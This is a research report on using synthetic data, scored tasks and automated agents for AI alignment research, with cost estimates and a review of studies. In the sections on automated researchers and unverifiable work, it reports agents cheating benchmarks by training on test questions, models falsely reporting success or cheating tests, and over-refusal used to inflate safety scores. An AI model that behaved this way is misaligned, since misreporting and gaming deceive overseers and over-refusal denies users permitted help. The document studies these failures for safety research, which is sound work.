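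In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to generate useful synthetic text without a stronger writing model. They found pairs of similar documents in a general corpus, trained a model to write the second document given the first, and used it to generate new text. They then pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the real and synthetic text together. Starting from 10 billion unique tokens, this gave 42% of the improvement in question-answering that came from having 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment with 50 billion unique tokens, it gave 48% of the improvement from using all 482 billion tokens they had. These are good results for a company running out of web text, but even the smaller experiment started with more than a hundred times as much text as the core alignment literature contains. A small field will therefore still need to use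 a writing model trained on other text.

### What it would cost for alignment

At EntiGraph's ratio, the 90 million tokens of core alignment text would become 31.5 billion. GPT-4-Turbo's list price in 2024 was $30 per million output tokens, so the output alone would have cost about $945,000. Tang and colleagues put the cost of gpt-oss-120b at about a fiftieth of that, or about $18,900. The astronomers' estimates imply a rate of about $3.30 per million tokens for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which would bring the total to roughly $105,000.

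Input tokens add to the cost, because every request must include the source text. If each request supplies a 3,000-token section and produces 1,000 tokens of new text, the model processes 94.5 billion input tokens. At $0.20 per million, a fiftieth of GPT-4-Turbo's input price, this adds $18,900. Supplying a whole 15,000-token paper each time would make the input five times as expensive, unless the provider charges less for repeated input.

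Training an 8-billion-parameter model for two passes over the resulting text would cost about $8,000, assuming it trains at two fifths the speed of Ponnock's 3-billion-parameter model and a GPU-hour costs $2.

The group could save most of this by expanding less. SPA reached 52.26% with 27 million synthetic tokens, about 20 times the source. At that point it had made nearly three quarters of its eventual gain with 6% of its final synthetic text. The group could also expand only a core of perhaps 600 papers, or 9 million tokens.

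| Plan | Expansion | Synthetic tokens | Reading and writing, gpt-oss-120b | Training, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 million tokens | 350 times | 31.5 billion | $38,000 | $8,000 |
| Core of 9 million tokens | 350 times | 3.15 billion | $3,800 | $800 |
| All 90 million tokens | 20 times | 1.8 billion | $2,200 | $450 |
| Core of 9 million tokens | 20 times | 180 million | $220 | $45 |

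The last plan is cheap enough to try before the others, and the closed-book score would show whether a larger plan is worthwhile. These estimates exclude the time researchers spend choosing and checking the documents. That time would probably cost more than the computing in every plan except the first.

The best documents to expand are important ones whose content the base model hasn't already learned. The group can find them by running its closed-book questions on the base model, then asking a few researchers which of the results the model missed still matter. Expanding these documents may also slightly improve the model's recall of documents outside the core. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the models also got better at answering questions about the others.

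A smaller selection may also be easier to learn. Lin and colleagues found that recall of facts from their original set of roughly 6,000 Wikipedia articles fell substantially when they added 4 or 16 times as many documents to the training. They restored it by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more general text, but that made the training run many times longer. StampyAI's alignment dataset has more than twice as many documents as that original set, and many are longer than an encyclopedia article, so a group that expands the whole dataset could well run into the same problem.

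### No new findings

Suppose two papers report that a monitoring method works on small models. A writing model can turn those papers into hundreds of explanations, case studies and discussions, but none of these can establish whether the method works on a large model. The mathematical account of EntiGraph includes the same limit, because accuracy stops rising once the model knows everything that follows from the source.

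Synthetic text can still be useful when it draws out what the documents imply. A paper on reward hacking and a post on oversight may together imply something that is in neither. EntiGraph would miss this because it works on one document at a time, though a model trained on its output could make some comparisons between articles. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model that wrote their synthetic text all the training documents at once and asked it to link one to the rest. The alignment corpus is too large for that, but the group could use search to find related papers and generate text from them together.

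The group needs a second set of questions, about results published after the newest source document, to test whether training has improved more than recall. If scores rise only on the first set, the assistant has become better at recalling the literature but not at predicting experiments. The group should also check the synthetic text for predictions, because the model generating it may word a guess as confidently as a measured result when prompted for implications.

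### Errors from the writing model

In the EntiGraph paper's check of 150 random sentences from its synthetic corpus, 53% were judged subjective, and the source supported 94% of the others. Even this low error rate would produce many errors in a large corpus. At 25 tokens per sentence, 31.5 billion tokens would contain about 1.26 billion sentences, and the same rates would give around 33 million factual sentences that the source doesn't support.

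Synthetic text generated from alignment papers would probably contain more errors than text generated from stories and magazine articles. Yang warns that a writing model may be more likely to make things up when the source is a complex research paper. Weaker writing models also make more mistakes. In the bootstrapping experiments, 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller run and 8.7% in the larger one contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

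The group can estimate the error rate in its synthetic text by having researchers compare a few hundred random sentences with their sources. A second model, preferably from another developer, can then check a much larger sample. A model from another developer is less likely to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the text. Every synthetic document should include a link to its source, so that the group can remove all the text derived from a paper that turns out to be wrong. The group would then have to retrain the specialist model.

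Some errors come from what the writing model learned in training. If a new paper overturns an older result, the model may still give the older one. The group can test for this by changing a few names and numbers in a copy of a well-known paper and checking whether the originals reappear in the synthetic text. If they keep reappearing, the model is relying on its training instead of the document.

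### When the variety runs out

Lin and colleagues found that paraphrases and generated questions stopped improving accuracy long before Active Reading did. They used self-BLEU to measure how much the synthetic documents from each source repeated the same short word sequences. Paraphrases and questions overlapped heavily even in small sets.

Training the writing model to produce more useful text can make this worse. Tang and colleagues tested SEAL, a method that rewards the writer when its text improves another model's answers. SEAL did best with small amounts of text, but its documents became so alike that accuracy levelled off at 74%, compared with 91% for SPA. An ordinary file compressor could shrink SEAL's text about 19-fold but SPA's only about 4-fold.

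Compression is therefore a quick test for collapse. Comparing the new text with the source is less informative. Yang measured how many word sequences the synthetic documents shared with the originals and found little overlap for either EntiGraph or plain rephrasing, although only EntiGraph kept improving strongly. More varied text does not always produce higher scores either. Active Reading's documents were slightly more varied than SPA's but led to slightly lower scores. The most reliable method is to train on a quarter of the synthetic text, then half, and stop generating more when the closed-book score stops rising.

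### When opinions turn into facts

The 53% of sentences that EntiGraph's creators called subjective were mostly interpretations, which they consider a reasonable part of understanding a story. But alignment researchers often disagree about interpretations. If a paper says that a result "might suggest" that models hide their goals, and it is rewritten many times, some versions will probably drop the "might". A model trained on them could then learn the claim as settled.

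Expansion also makes one person's view look like a consensus. At 350 to 1, a forum post of 3,600 tokens would become about 1.3 million tokens of explanations, case studies and imaginary discussions that all start from the same premise. If the group leaves out the comments, the best objections to the post may be missing from the synthetic text. SPA's instruction to keep strictly to the source reduces invention but can't correct a one-sided source.

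Nobody seems to have measured directly how often this happens. The bootstrapping experiments contain one clear case of a changed opinion. The original reviewer complained that Café Lestat, a coffee shop in San Diego, had average baristas who couldn't make excellent espresso, but a synthetic document based on the review called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. A small model wrote that document without instructions to be faithful, so a strong model with a careful prompt should do better. But a reader who saw only the synthetic version couldn't tell that the judgement had been reversed.

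The group can reduce the risk by requiring the writing model to give the author and date of every contested claim, and by expanding a post together with its strongest replies. It can then compare how often words such as "may" and "suggests" appear in the source and in the synthetic text.

Researchers should test the trained model separately. They could ask the model about 50 claims on which the field disagrees, both before and after training. They should word some questions neutrally and others as if the claim were true. If the model accepts more of the claims after training, or stops mentioning who disputes them, they should leave the contested documents out of the expansion and put them in the search library, where the assistant can read the original argument alongside the replies.

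## When the shortage is of tasks and feedback, not text

Search and synthetic expansion both work from documents that alignment researchers have already finished. When people in the field complain of too little data, they often mean too few things like expert opinions on whether a piece of work is good, which no library holds.

### What the complaint is about

In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives data scarcity as one reason developers might fail to get expert-level alignment research even from a model capable of it. The field is young, so it has few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. A larger corpus might ease the shortage of examples but not of experts.

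In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski (2024) reported that the same models that helped him with programming gave him only garbage on his own part of the field, which is close to mathematical philosophy. One explanation he had heard was that models see much less text of that kind than code, and he thought this might be important. He also disliked that the models agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him, which more papers on decision theory would not have fixed.

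Demski proposed that experts spend a lot of time correcting specific passages. A researcher would highlight a faulty sentence, choose or write a correction, and see how it would change the model's other answers before accepting it. His complaint is mostly about versions of Claude before Claude 3. General models have since become far better at mathematics without a special supply of alignment text, so his experience is weak evidence about what they lack now.

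An early proposal on the field's forums was for researchers to record their meetings, screens, keystrokes and document edit histories, perhaps with a spoken commentary. A ten-page paper can take years of thought, most of which never appears in it. A model trained on edit histories could practise predicting an author's next deletion or insertion, and it could learn from reviewers' comments how researchers respond to criticism.

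These complaints concern different kinds of data, and a field can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

| Kind of data | Example | What a model could learn from it | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | A paper on detecting deception | The field's findings, arguments and terms | Mostly public |
| Expert judgements | A researcher's choice between two proposals, with reasons | Which work experts think is worth doing | Mostly in people's heads, with some in reviews and forum comments |
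| Research records | Drafts, meeting notes, a log of failed training runs | How researchers revise and abandon ideas | Private files, if anyone kept them |
| Scored problems | A model to improve and a benchmark that measures the improvement | How to produce work that scores well | Public for well-known failures, missing for much of the rest |

### A chemistry model trained on problems

Chemistry is a good test of whether scored problems can replace domain text. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe ether0, a model they built at the research organisation FutureHouse. They started from Mistral Small, a general model with 24 billion parameters. Without further pretraining on chemistry text, they trained it on 640,730 problems covering 375 tasks, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula or changing a molecule so that it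 dissolves more easily. The model reasons in ordinary language and then writes a molecule or reaction as a line of characters.

The training had four stages:

1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote sample solutions. It was right less than 1% of the time on many tasks, but the researchers kept wrong answers because they only wanted to teach a way of working. After filtering and shortening, they had 14,021 examples.
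2. Seven copies of the model practised on different groups of tasks through reinforcement learning.
3. The researchers collected correct solutions from those seven training runs and used them to train a single model on all the tasks.
4. The combined model practised on everything together. This took 384 H100 processors four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $74,000 at two dollars an hour.

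In the practice stages, the model attempts each problem several times, and a scorer gives each attempt a reward. The training program then calculates:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, for a reward of 1 each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Narayanan and colleagues found that this was at times true of up to 90% of the problems in a training step, so they kept a store of problems that the model had recently solved on some attempts but not others, and drew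 part of each step from it. An alignment group would have the same difficulty, since the model learns almost nothing from a hard open problem that it never solves.

Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 beat leading general models, models trained for general chemistry, and human experts at designing molecules, and that it needed less data than specialised models. They tested it on new problems of the kinds it had practised, so the result doesn't show that ether0 is better at chemistry in general. Its base model, Mistral Small, had presumably learned some chemistry from its general training. The experiment shows that the model didn't need extra chemistry text to become good at these tasks.

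Chemistry is unusually well suited to this because chemists had already built large databases from physical experiments, and checking a molecule is often much easier than designing one. A program could check most of the answers. But for more than a quarter of the problems, the scorer relied on another model's predictions of, for example, solubility, and training can teach a model to exploit the errors in such predictions. Some of ether0's answers met the stated requirements but contained undesirable chemical structures, so the researchers filtered those out and added a bonus for better molecules. About 16,000 problems concerned properties such as toxicity and scent, for which no accurate scorer existed. The researchers made these multiple-choice, using answers already measured in a laboratory.

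### Automated researchers with benchmarks to improve

Some alignment work can be scored too, because public benchmarks exist for failures such as deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten such failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general model. Most of the work took place in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

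Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature and the results so far, choose a method, and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data. For each of three to five benchmarks, the scoring program calculated:

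share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third scores zero.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured). For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

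For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct contest. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents learned from every result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, which may partly reflect how harsh the scoring is on a first attempt. The researchers would probably have done much better if they could also have tested and revised their ideas, though they cost $150 an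 hour, compared with about $4 for an agent.

A fairer experiment tested whether human ideas helped the agents. The agents started from one of the researchers' ideas in each of thirty new runs and chose their own direction in another thirty. Both groups performed about equally well. For problems like these, with many published methods and quick scoring, a few more expert suggestions seem to add little.

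The methods did not need much training data either. The median method used about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for hallucination, and for most failures the better methods did not use more examples than the others. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could do. When the agents could use any permitted data but only ordinary fine-tuning, they closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one additional training technique raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These were single runs on one failure, but they suggest that the choice of training method mattered much more than the supply of examples.

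An early test on a much stronger model had a similar result. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### Whether the literature survey mattered

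The agents did use alignment text, which they got through search. Before each run, four other agents searched the web and wrote a shared guide to earlier methods, including the steps and settings needed to reproduce them. Chen and colleagues then repeated the sycophancy run with parts of this setup removed.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Survey, web and one another's results | 23.3% |
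| Survey and web, without one another's results | 17.1% |
| A saved survey and one another's results, without the web | 29.4% |
| One another's results only | 20.7% |

Without web access, agents given the survey scored nearly nine points higher than agents without it. But agents with both the survey and the web scored six points lower than agents with the survey alone. Chance is a more likely explanation for that drop than distraction by the web, because Chen and colleagues ran each arrangement once and found that repeating an arrangement could change the score by more than these differences. The survey probably helped, but this experiment can't show how much.

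Even in the run with neither survey nor web, Claude presumably knew some alignment literature from pretraining. The comparison therefore tests how much it helps to have the papers at hand, and gives little evidence about how an agent would do if it had never encountered the field.

Published work may also narrow the range of methods that agents try. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed the same published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. In two further runs, a judge model accepted only proposals it rated as surprising, and benchmark scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the unusual method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A larger literature might give agents more approaches to try, or only more papers about the most popular one.

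### What a benchmark can miss

A score is useful only if raising it requires the improvement researchers want. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and lowered the model's score on the other.

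A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed a check for excessive refusals. The best version that passed all the checks scored 21.6. Without the refusal check, the researchers would have chosen a much less helpful model and recorded it as a large gain in safety.

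Even the main runs may have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on this measure fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With only 200 test questions, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance.

The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes worse behaviour on an earlier benchmark, where agents had to turn basic models into useful assistants. Some downloaded the test questions and trained the models on them. Scores on that benchmark still rose quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 23.2% for the best agent in March 2026, though human teams scored 51.1%.

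### Work that people cannot easily check

Many of the most important questions in alignment have no benchmark. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where the standard is unclear. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, because training a model on their approval teaches it to make the mistakes they miss.

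One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a more capable model. Researchers can't safely give that model a chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose they all depend on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and makes all ten useless. The chance of missing the danger is then about 10%, however carefully the researchers ran each test. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI model do the research, because the copies share training and blind spots.

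Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a risk without measuring how often it occurs, but they point to warning signs in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A reviewer can catch that deception by running the code, but would find it much harder to catch a subtle mistake in an argument about a future model's motives.

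Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of judging results. He expects the most trouble with conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways to check the rest. This could work if the experiments show how models behave on tasks that people can't check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet predict this behavior reliably.

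*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (Clymer, 2025) suggests grading how an agent reaches its conclusions. Reviewers would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, and reward the agent for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties. They would then test whether this behavior carries over to harder questions. One test is to remove 2020–2025 alignment research from the training data and see how much of it the agent can rediscover. Clymer acknowledges that the approach needs an agent that is already making an honest effort. An agent that mainly wants approval could learn only to look careful. The rediscovery test is also impractical for a small group, because commercial models have already been trained on much of that research.

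Existing papers can still provide some scored tasks. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work, scored by how well another model could predict the original papers' conclusions from them. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a completed project and asking them to continue it, which would require the kind of records that researchers rarely keep.

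### When the agent has to find the idea itself

The successes above mostly involved improving on known methods. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the work. The same failures appeared with a different model and different agent software. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the results harder to explain away.

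It was worth checking a second setup because an agent's software can keep its model from performing as well as it could. MINT Research reports that on ARC, a reasoning test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept the model's private reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. Even with a second setup, two research questions are a very small sample.

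Even a clear measure of success may not be enough when the agent has to find the idea itself. Suppose a group asked a model to invent a training method as good as one published after the model's training data ended. A benchmark could score every attempt, but if none came close, the model would learn little from the scores.

More of the field's literature would help only if it described the new method, and a searchable library could then supply the method just as well as further training. Neither could supply a method that no one had written down yet.

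AI companies describe more progress in their own labs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Anthropic reports that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. These accounts are compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' results if most research decisions are routine and a few difficult ones determine whether a project succeeds.

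### Which parts of alignment work have usable feedback

The group can divide its own work in a similar way before deciding what to collect.

| Part of the work | Available feedback | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiments | Software tests and repeated runs | Good, if someone watches for cheating |
| Proving a mathematical result | A proof checker | Very good, once people agree that the theorem is the right one |
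| Reducing a known failure | Several benchmarks, one of them hidden, plus audits | Fairly good |
| Predicting an experiment's result | The result, if it is new to the model | Good, but each new answer requires an experiment |
| Choosing between proposals | Expert judgements | Mixed, because experts often disagree |
| Developing concepts, as in much of agent foundations | Arguments and expert judgements | Poor, unless the work leads to a theorem or a testable prediction |
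| Deciding whether a more capable model is safe | Indirect evidence and expert judgements | Poor, with no safe way to test the conclusion |

A single project can include several of these. For example, an agent might write excellent code for an honesty test that doesn't measure honesty. The group could let the agent write the code independently and have a researcher approve the test's design and the interpretation of its results.

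### What judgements and records would cost

At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a researcher who takes 20 minutes to compare two proposals costs $50. Having two researchers compare each of 400 pairs would cost $40,000, which is affordable for a test that the group can reuse. Training needs more pairs. A thousand would cost $100,000, and one pair for each of ether0's problems would cost $64 million and take more than 200 years of full-time work.

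Spending more money would not remove the disagreements. Even on the filtered pairs in the TASTE benchmark, people agree only an estimated 77% of the time, so the group should ask for reasons as well as choices. A model that learns to predict one researcher's preferences may help that researcher but mislead everyone else.

Records of experiments are cheaper and probably more useful at first. Wang and colleagues improved predictions with records that described little more than a change and its effect. If a researcher takes 15 minutes to write down what they tried, what they expected and what happened, each entry costs $37.50, and a thousand cost $37,500. If the entries leave out failures, the log will have the same gap as the published literature.

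Recording the work itself costs more. One researcher who has filmed himself working estimated that narrating his thoughts made the work take 10% to 20% longer. If ten people did this for four hours a week over 48 weeks, they would produce 1,920 hours of recordings and lose 192 to 384 hours of work, worth about $29,000 to $58,000. Someone would also have to transcribe the recordings and remove private information. Colleagues may not want a camera in their meetings, and people may stop voicing half-formed ideas if they know a company might train on them. Edit histories and code repositories are easier to start with because many already exist, although the group still needs everyone's permission.

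Agents can produce some records much more cheaply. Running five of Chen and colleagues' agents for 48 hours cost at most $960 in model use, or about $6 for each of roughly 160 methods. Each method also took half an hour of processor time. Every attempt comes with a score and a description written before the result, and most attempts don't win. A group could build a useful log of failed experiments this way without taking much of anyone's time, but only for problems that already have a benchmark. For conceptual work, the records and judgements still have to come from the few people who do it.
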